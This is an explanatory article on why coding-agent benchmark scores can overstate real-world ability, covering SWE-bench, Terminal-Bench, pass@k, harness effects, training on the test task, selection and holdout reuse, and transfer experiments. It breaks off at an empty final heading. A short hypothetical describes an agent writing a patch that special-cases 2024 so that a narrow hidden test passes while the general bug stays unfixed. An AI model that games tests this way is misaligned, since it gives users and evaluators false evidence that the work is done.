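# Benchmark over-fitting and the gap between test scores and real-world reliability in AI coding agents

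## What do coding and agent benchmarks measure, and what is over-fitting?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. For software work, those systems are now mostly agents, which are language models that work in steps, reading files, editing them and running commands until the task seems done. Scores have risen quickly. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested language models on repairing faults in public software projects, and the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on a screened subset of the same tasks, according to a table of published scores from R&D World (2026).

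Benchmark over-fitting occurs when a model improves more on a benchmark than on the wider range of tasks the benchmark represents. Readers can't tell from the score alone how much of a rise from 2% to 95% is over-fitting. That depends on what the tests contain, what counts as a pass, and how developers train the models.

### Three families of test

The oldest type of coding benchmark consists of small, self-contained problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Each exercise gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. In one of the easier exercises, the function should add 1 to every number in a list. Unit tests, small programs that compare the function's output with the right answer, then check whether the solution works. The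 team wrote the exercises by hand because their training data came from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code and already held solutions to problems from many other sources.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same worry by recording when each problem appeared, so that testers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. The problems come from programming contests on three websites. There were 511 in May 2024 and 1,055 in the sixth release, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents.

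SWE-bench began the second family, repository repair. A repository is all of a project's code, and those in SWE-bench average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The human fix changed about 33 lines on average, so the agent must find the right few lines before it can fix them. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extended repository repair to 1,632 tasks in seven programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro is a later successor.

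The third family of benchmarks tests work at the command line, the text window in which engineers install software, configure machines and run programs. Terminal-Bench, the standard example, launched in May 2025 with 80 tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment) where the agent works, tests of the finished result, and a reference solution. In one early task, the agent had to fit two peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light. The data file gave wavelengths, but scientists normally use wavenumbers. The agent missed the difference and produced peaks with negative heights. It announced a sanity check, which failed to catch them.

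Terminal-Bench's maintainers revise the benchmark in numbered versions. In version 4.0, released in August 2026, they dropped eight tasks and repaired 19 others. The Terminal-Bench team said it dropped two of the eight because the latest models all solved them every time, and another two because their solutions had become public. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the leading entry, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, solves 64.8% of the remaining 66 tasks.

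### One SWE-bench task, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a sound task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value.

The agent receives that report (an "issue" on GitHub) and all of the SymPy code as it stood before the fix. It never sees the tests or the reference patch, the fix a human contributor wrote at the time. It has to find kernS, work out why the variable is empty, and edit the code.

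Grading software then applies the agent's edits and runs two groups of tests, without anyone reading the code. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct change. Here, the test runs kernS on the formula from the report and checks the answer. Pass-to-pass tests check that features that worked before still work, and the median SWE-bench task has 51 of them. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, so an agent that fixes the crash but breaks one old feature gets no credit for the task.

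This design let Jimenez and colleagues build tasks in bulk from existing pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. They collected about 90,000 from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and discarded any candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

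Because the tasks were mass-produced, some were flawed. In one, the hidden test required an exact warning message that contributors had settled on in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI therefore worked with SWE-bench's creators to have 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. The worst of the three ratings counted, and a 2 or a 3 on either question removed the task, as did any other serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many as it could of those that would take a developer over an hour and picking the rest at random. The result was SWE-bench Verified, for about two years the most quoted test of coding agents. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it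 and explains why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The screening made the set fairer but also skewed it toward a few projects and quick bug fixes. Django, a web framework, supplies about 46% of the tasks. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that five projects supply over 80% of the tasks and that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes. They also found that the reviewers expected about nine in ten tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

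### Attempts, harnesses and training

Most coding scores are pass@1, the share of tasks solved when each task gets one attempt. Chen and colleagues defined the general form, pass@k, as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it they generated *n* solutions to each problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and averaged over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

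The fraction is the probability that *k* solutions drawn from the *n* generated are all wrong. For *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the plain success rate. The score depends heavily on *k*. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem (pass@1), and 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts and only one had to pass the tests. Programmers seldom have a finished test suite to select a correct attempt, so pass@1 is closer to what a user experiences.

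A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools. The model only produces text, so the harness prompts it, carries out the commands it writes, and feeds back the results in a loop. (Some researchers call this the scaffold, and keep "harness" for the software that runs the test.) *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's score on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard varied by 19.4 percentage points depending on the harness, while different Claude models in a single harness spanned 22.8 points. Leaderboard entries are not a controlled experiment, and the paper also found that elaborate harnesses add less on issue repair as models get stronger. Still, when two models are tested in different harnesses, the difference in their scores may come mostly from the harnesses. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding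 Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* accordingly lists each model together with its harness, and averages three attempts per task.

Developers train the model itself in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing that includes public code. Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower set of examples. For example, Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 19,000 pairs of issues and human fixes, all from projects outside their benchmark.

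In reinforcement learning (RL), the model practises on tasks instead of learning from examples. A program checks each attempt and assigns a reward, and training makes the behaviour behind well-scored attempts more likely. In coding, the checker is usually a set of tests, so the software that grades a benchmark can also be used for training, with different tasks. Multi-SWE-bench provides 1,632 tasks for testing and a further 4,723 as a start on RL training data.

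### Over-fitting, and four other ways a score can mislead

An invented task helps distinguish the causes. Suppose a public calendar library has a function that counts the days between two dates but ignores leap years. A user reports that it returns one day between 28 February and 1 March 2024 instead of two. The hidden test checks that pair of dates.

Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of tasks in the same format, each with a tidy report, an example that reproduces the fault and a single function to repair. The calendar task is not among them. The model learns habits that suit this format, such as going straight to the function in the report and stopping once the example works. It fixes the calendar bug, and its benchmark score rises from 50% to 70%. Its success rate on the requests that the company's own engineers handle in a normal week, many of them vague and spread over several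 systems, rises from 30% to 35%. About 15 points of the 20-point benchmark gain are over-fitting, even though the model was not shown the benchmark's answers and every solution that passed was correct.

Training on the test task, an old practice, means training a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses, but not on the benchmark's actual items. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex further on correct stand-alone functions, the form that HumanEval uses, and its pass@1 rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. We can't tell from HumanEval alone whether that nine-point gain was skill that would carry over to other programming. Selection can also create a gap between benchmark scores and real-world skill, even without further training. If a company builds ten versions of a model or harness and releases the top scorer, it has partly chosen the one that happens to suit the test.

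In practice, the difference between two scores is harder to interpret than in the invented case, because two tests are rarely equally difficult. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench and 33.8% on version 3.0, but this drop is not evidence of over-fitting. The Terminal-Bench team built 3.0 to be harder, and every model they compared on the two versions dropped steeply. Stronger evidence would be a model that does worse on the second test than other models with the same score on the first. Jain and colleagues found this pattern in 2024. Some models did well on both HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, while others, mostly fine-tuned versions of openly available models, did well only on HumanEval. They interpreted this as possible over-fitting, but the same pattern would appear if the fine-tuning data had included HumanEval's answers.

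Memorised answers are a separate cause of inflated scores. The calendar library is public, so its later, corrected version may well be in the model's pre-training data. The model can then reproduce the leap-year fix from memory, with little reasoning about why it works. This is called contamination, which means that a benchmark's tasks or answers are present in the training data. New tasks of the same kind reveal memorisation, because memorised answers don't help solve them. They don't reveal the habits that the over-fitted model learned from the benchmark's format, because those habits work just as well on new tasks in that format.

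Faulty grading can raise or lower a score. An agent might write a patch that treats 2024 as a special case and leaves 2028 broken. If the hidden test checks only 2024, the patch gets a false pass. Another agent might handle every leap year correctly but get a false fail because the test tries to load a helper function whose name isn't in the bug report.

Benchmark tasks can also differ from real work. If an agent understands leap years and fixes the bug properly without special practice, its score is valid evidence of how well it handles small, well-described bugs. The score is still misleading as evidence of how well the agent would design a booking system or investigate a complaint that "the monthly figures look odd". *TerminalWorld* (2026) makes this criticism of command-line benchmarks, whose tasks often differ from developers' routine work.

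Finally, agents can be inconsistent between runs. An agent given the calendar task ten times may produce a good fix in six of them, but a single attempt records only a pass or a fail. Averaging repeated attempts gives a steadier score, but it doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time. A pass@1 of 60% could come from an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks, or from one that solves any task six times in ten. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does.

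One score can suffer from several of these at once.

### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. An arithmetic exam written in difficult prose, for example, may partly test reading. A coding benchmark has construct validity to the extent that "resolves software issues" or "implements features" accurately describes what an agent must do to pass.

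*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) suggests that a benchmark's label is an unreliable guide to what it tests. The paper compares the reference patches of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks by how widely the change spreads through the project, how much it adds relative to what it removes, and how heavily used, often edited and complex the surrounding code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures, including pairs with the same label. For example, FeatureBench and FeatBench both test "feature implementation", but their tasks differ so much that a high score on one is weak evidence about the other. In FeatureBench, at least 100 lines are deleted from a working project and the agent must restore their functionality, usually with the outlines of the missing functions left in place. FeatBench uses real changes to existing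 functions and gives no hints about how to write them.

A narrow test can still be valid for a narrow claim. Brand and Denain judged that near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own, but much weaker evidence about private code the models have never seen. Even if the narrow claim holds for models whose makers gave the benchmark's format no special attention, it may fail for later models trained on thousands of tasks in that format.

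## Why could practice on contests and exam-style tasks raise scores more than ability?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks narrow practice may explain why AI models do well on hard tests but still make elementary mistakes. He made this argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

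### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever points out that developers don't have to think much about what to include in pre-training, because they want all the text they can get. In RL, they have to choose from an enormous variety of tasks. He suspects that developers, perhaps without noticing, choose tasks that will help on the benchmarks they plan to report, because they want good numbers on release day. He adds that what models learn on one kind of task carries over only weakly to others.

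The gap requires both training tasks modelled on the benchmarks and poor generalisation. If models generalised well, practice on benchmark-like tasks would make them better engineers too. If they generalised poorly but developers chose training tasks without regard to the benchmarks, benchmark scores would suffer along with real-world performance.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve short algorithmic problems. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the 100-hour student would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the 10,000-hour student, only more so, because developers collect every existing contest problem and then generate variations.

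The comparison is persuasive partly because of how he set it up. Anyone who does very well after 100 hours must have had unusual aptitude, and we expect aptitude to help in a career. The story is a good reason to treat a high score as weaker evidence of general ability when a lot of practice went into it. It doesn't show that the practice was useless, since the 10,000-hour student may well be a better engineer than they would have been without it.

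Patel suggested two responses. Developers could widen the range of training tasks, so that a model that has mastered contests also practises building good applications of many kinds. They could also look for a training method that lets a model learn from one kind of task and improve at others. Widening the range could close much of the gap even if Sutskever is right about generalisation, since a model doesn't need to generalise to work it has already practised. But someone has to build and grade every new kind of task, and good judgement about a codebase is much harder to grade than a contest answer. If skills carry over only weakly between tasks, developers could have to add a very large number of them.

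Some of the argument rests on observation. Developers do have to choose RL tasks, though the contrast with pre-training is less sharp than Sutskever made it, because developers can also choose pre-training text with benchmarks in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and, by default, keeps only the top 10% of the text. Published work also includes cases of RL-style practice on tasks similar to a benchmark's. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares its 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents with 3,251 benchmark problems, including those of three versions of Terminal-Bench, to look for copies and close paraphrases. This check guards against contamination, but developers can still train on new tasks of the same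 kind.

Companies also have a clear motive to train their models on contests and exam-style tasks. They now establish their models' standing mainly through press releases and blog posts, which highlight results on a selection of benchmarks, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026).

How the leading companies choose their RL tasks is still conjecture, and Sutskever hedged this part with "from what I hear" and "I think". Poor generalisation is the least settled premise. He called it obvious that models generalise much worse than people, but he gave an argument rather than measurements. He reasoned that people must be better learners because they learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution can't have prepared them for either. Even if he is right, comparing models with people doesn't show how much contest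 practice helps a model with other programming, which would take transfer experiments to measure.

### Training on the test task

Researchers have measured what practice does to scores on question-answering and mathematics tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models, which are models that have had pre-training and no fine-tuning. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. They split the models at November 2023, because from about then developers' reports began to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into pre-training. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted this equation to the scores:

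$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pre-training, *c*ₑ is the point below which models only guess, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and *ε* is random noise. *θ* is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones at equal computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

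The team then gave every model the same practice before testing it again. The practice for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 math problems. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models improved a great deal with the practice and newer ones much less, as we'd expect if the newer ones had already had similar practice.

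Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the score gap between old and new models using only old ones. They gave copies of the old models practice on exam-style tasks. The practised copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the actual gaps. Further practice for both groups removed the difference.

A change of format suggests that memorised answers weren't the main reason newer models scored higher. Testers usually score two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Scored that way, newer models had no significant advantage. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The content hadn't changed, so the lead came mostly from skill at multiple choice.

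Practice can therefore change which model seems best. Before the correction, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. With equal practice, the three families performed about equally well relative to the computation their makers had spent. The apparent progress since November 2023, per unit of computation, shrank to about a sixth of its original size. The paper compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an edge. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. For the invented calendar library, the equivalent would be giving every company's model the same thousands of tidy bug reports before comparing them.

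Giving every model the same practice before testing shows which would be best once all of them have prepared. Someone who plans to use a model without further training may reasonably care more about the uncorrected score, because practice on a task really does make a model better at it.

Two later papers tested the method. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks then ranked the models in the same order. The average Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks ranked a given pair of models in the same order roughly 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. But the models were small by current standards, with at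 most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of the benchmarks were multiple choice.

A weakness of the method is that someone has to choose the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that this choice could change one model's score on a mathematics benchmark by over 16 points. They replaced the fine-tuning with two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model practises on a single question with a known answer. In the second, it answers the benchmark's own questions many times, and training rewards its most common answer to each question, so the correct answers aren't needed.

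Wang and Heckel applied this to a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to versions of it that other teams had trained to reason better. Those teams had reported an average gain of about 27 points from their training. The advantage almost vanished once all the models had received equal preparation. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs and kept its lead.

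Wang and Heckel concluded that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. I don't think their experiment settles that, because the preparation is itself RL on several hundred mathematics problems and might teach the base model some of the same reasoning skill. They found that models prepared on half of the questions did about as well on the other half. The models are therefore unlikely to have merely adapted to particular questions, but they could still have gained either familiarity with the task or quickly learned skill. None of these experiments tested coding agents, so the size of the effect in coding agents is unknown.

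### Picking the best of many variants

A score can also rise with no extra practice at all. Suppose a company builds 20 variants of an agent, and each would solve 80% of all the tasks a benchmark could have included. The company runs each variant once on 500 tasks and reports the best result. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in one variant's score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

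or 1.8 points. If the 20 errors are independent, the largest will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above zero. So the company can expect to report about 83.3% for an agent whose true rate is 80%. On an 89-task benchmark, the standard error is 4.2 points and the expected inflation about 8. A fresh set of tasks would bring the winner back to about 80%.

Independent errors are the worst case here, because selection can only exploit differences between variants. If all 20 failed exactly the same tasks, they would get the same score and there would be no lucky one to pick. (That shared score could still be too high, if the benchmark happened to contain few hard tasks.) When every pair of variants has the same correlation *ρ* between its errors, the expected inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*):

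| Tasks | Independent errors | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.3 points | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 89 | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

The middle column roughly matches results from image recognition. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6. Variants of a single coding agent may be more alike than that, but each variant's results also vary by chance from run to run, independently of the others.

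In practice the variants will also differ in true ability, so picking the top scorer is still sensible, but its score overstates its ability.

### What happens when developers keep looking at the score

Developers usually test, adjust and test again, whereas the example assumes that the company builds all its variants before it sees any results. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that repeated testing is riskier because once a team changes its model in response to a test score, the model is no longer independent of the test data. The score can then keep rising while true performance does not improve.

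In an extreme case, a team submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions. The luckiest set will score about 57%. But if the team keeps every set that scored above 50% and takes a majority vote on each question, the combined answers will score about 79%, yet the same method will do no better than chance on new questions. Each set's score reveals a little about the right answers, and voting combines that information. Mania and colleagues summarise the general theory, in which the possible error for *k* models and *n* test items grows like √(log *k*/*n*) if nobody uses the scores to design the models, and up to √(*k*/*n*) if somebody does.

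*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes Thresholdout, an algorithm for reusing a test safely. Developers never see the test data. They send a question, such as how accurate a model is, and the algorithm computes the answer on both the training data and the test data. If the two answers are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals very little about the test. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test figure with random noise added and counts that answer towards a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops answering. Hardt puts the number of safe uses at roughly the square of the number of test items.

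For competitions, Avrim Blum and Hardt designed a simpler algorithm, the Ladder. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The voting trick then fails, because the team can't see which of its bad submissions scored slightly better than the others. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gave a randomised version with a better guarantee. Halving the leaderboard's possible error now takes a test about six times as large, compared with eight times under the earlier guarantee.

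Both algorithms depend on an organiser who keeps the test hidden and controls the feedback, but anyone can download SWE-bench Verified and run it as often as they like.

### Image classifiers mostly kept their ranking

Researchers had tuned image-recognition models against the same public test images for about a decade, which by this theory should have seriously inflated their scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

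The order of the models barely changed, though, and better models lost less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the top model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Across all models, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If tuning to the old images had caused the drops, later models should have lost more, since their designers had more past results to learn from.

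Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Over-fitting that affected every model equally would also have kept the models in the same order, but it's hard to see why methods from before and after years of tuning would over-fit equally.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* also found little evidence of substantial over-fitting in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. It compared contestants' rankings on two test sets. Contestants could check their progress repeatedly against the first, and the organisers used the second only once, to decide the final ranking.

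Similar models make similar errors, which is part of the explanation, and the size of the tests is another part. Mania and colleagues calculated that a test of 50,000 images can score about 257,000 models and, with 95% probability, measure the accuracy of every one to within one percentage point, provided nobody designs the models in response to the scores. Coding benchmarks are far smaller. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so even if it is used to test only one model, with a true success rate of 80%, the score will often be off by more than a point.

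Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because they replicate and scores don't. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he cites ImageNot, a dataset researchers built from noisy web images to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

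Hardt doesn't extend this reassurance to language models. The ImageNot researchers trained every design on the same images, but language-model developers each assemble their own data, and outsiders can't tell how much of it resembles the test. A worse model may score higher because it "simply crammed better", in his words, so even the ranking is unreliable unless every model gets the same preparation first.

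## Does training for one coding task improve others?

Sutskever's explanation of the gap depends on skills carrying over only weakly from one kind of task to another. Researchers can test that by training a model on one kind of task and comparing its scores on others before and after. Their results conflict. Small models trained for SWE-bench mostly got no better at related coding tasks, while a much larger model improved on every outside benchmark its trainers tried.

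### Better at SWE-bench, but not at Django

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, 2026) tested whether models trained for SWE-bench had become better at programming in general. The researchers built three new kinds of task from one snapshot of Django. Django supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, so any general skill the models had gained should have shown up on the new tasks.

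In method generation, the model gets a file with one method (a function that belongs to a class) missing and writes it from a description of what it should do. In method completion, the file breaks off halfway through a method and the model writes the rest. In program repair, the file contains one broken method, which the model has to find and fix using the error messages from Django's tests. To grade the answers, the team replaced each method with a stub that returns nothing, noted which of Django's tests then failed, and required a solution to pass all of those tests. They used 3,180 methods for training and 359 for testing, and kept related classes in the same set.

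They then took seven public models that other teams had trained for SWE-bench, and compared each with the base model it started from. The comparison covered the three Django tasks and 341 recent LiveCodeBench problems. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
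| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Performance got worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench and improved in the other 10. Six of the seven models got worse at program repair, even though SWE-bench consists mostly of bug fixes.

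SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B account for about seven-eighths of the net loss. Only these two models sometimes failed to follow the instructions. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for example, wrapped its answers in tags that the grader couldn't read. The other five models lost an average of 1.2 points, improving in nine comparisons and declining in eleven. Training added 17 to 33 points to their SWE-bench Verified scores but made almost no difference elsewhere. Formatting explains only part of the losses. On the Django tasks, 47.2% of the newly failed answers had formatting or parsing errors, and the rest had mistakes in the code itself.

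Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on each of the three Django tasks separately. Each fine-tuned model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained on. On the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, scores fell in 13 of the 18 comparisons and rose in five. After training on method completion, the larger model's score on program repair fell from 47.4% to 24.5%.

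These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and each had one attempt per problem. A change of 2.5 points on a Django task is only nine problems, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. A more serious limit is that the seven public models were trained to work inside a harness, but the main tests ran without one. To measure the effect, Shibaev and colleagues ran method generation inside a harness called SWE-agent, with a limit of ten steps. In that setup, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 39.6% of the problems and its base model 8.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version, which had done badly without a harness, solved 24.5%, and its base model solved none.

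So the training taught these models how to work through a harness, a skill they could use on a new task. It's less clear that it taught them to write better code. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 63.5% of the tasks, about the same as its base model when it simply wrote the method (64.1%).

The same tests also show broad progress between generations of commercial models. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on all three Django tasks, by 8 to 18 points. Shibaev and colleagues accept that newer models are better at programming in general, but they object to treating one high score as evidence of general improvement, especially when a team has trained a model for that benchmark.

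### Reinforcement learning on expert-written tasks

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, reported much stronger transfer in October 2026. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, using only RL on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of the tasks the agent changes an existing repository, and in the other 700 it produces something at the command line. The agent never sees the tests that grade the requested work.

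The reward for one attempt is

$$R = \mathbf{1}\left[\text{every pass-to-pass test passes}\right] \times \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F} F_j$$

where *N*_F is the number of checks on the requested work and *F*ⱼ is the result of check *j*, from 0 to 1. The bracket equals 1 if everything that worked before still works, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing earns 0.25. An attempt that satisfies all 12 but breaks one existing feature earns 0. Command-line tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so their reward is simply the share of checks satisfied.

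Partial credit helps because this kind of RL compares attempts at the same task. The model attempts each task eight times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from a group if all eight attempts get the same result. If the model solves a task one time in ten, that happens in 43% of groups, nearly always because every attempt failed. With partial credit, the model can still learn from the failed attempts that came closest.

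The trained model scored higher on all six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
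| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

In DeepSWE (no relation to the model DeepSWE-Preview), agents add original features to existing projects. In SWE-Marathon, they build complete systems, and experts estimate that some of these would take a person up to 400 hours. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon is the largest in the table but the least certain, because it comes from solving five tasks instead of one. Mehta and colleagues got stronger evidence by pooling the results, counting the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench once. They found that chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. The pooled gain was also significant on the benchmarks released after Surge had collected its training tasks, so copied tasks can't explain it.

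These intervals account for random variation in the evaluation but not in the training. Mehta and colleagues trained the model once and tested it once on each benchmark. Two of the "before" scores came from public leaderboards. In the team's own run of the original model on DeepSWE, it scored 26.5% instead of 31.0%, so the gain in the table may be too small.

How much of this improvement counts as transfer depends on how much the tests differed from the training tasks. The repository tasks used in training copy SWE-bench's format and the command-line tasks copy Terminal-Bench's, so some of the gain may come from training on the kind of task being tested. Four of the six benchmarks also used a harness much like the one in training, but the model improved with two harnesses it had never trained with, and no training task was as long as a SWE-Marathon task. All six benchmarks provide a written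 specification and use automatic checks, unlike the vague requests that engineers handle in a normal week. Some of SWE-Bench Pro's tests are also faulty.

Mehta and colleagues also read runs in which the trained model solved a task that the original model failed. In one, the specification listed 20 requirements for a web framework, and number 18 required two functions to belong to a particular object. The original model wrote working functions but put them in the wrong place, and it passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137. In another run, the trained model had to write a program that decompresses files but had no compressed files for testing, so it first wrote a compressor to make some.

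Half of the original model's failed DeepSWE runs had passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that training mainly taught the model to finish tasks, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. The examples fit that conclusion, but they come only from successful runs, so they don't show how often the trained model still leaves out a requirement.

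### Practice on office work

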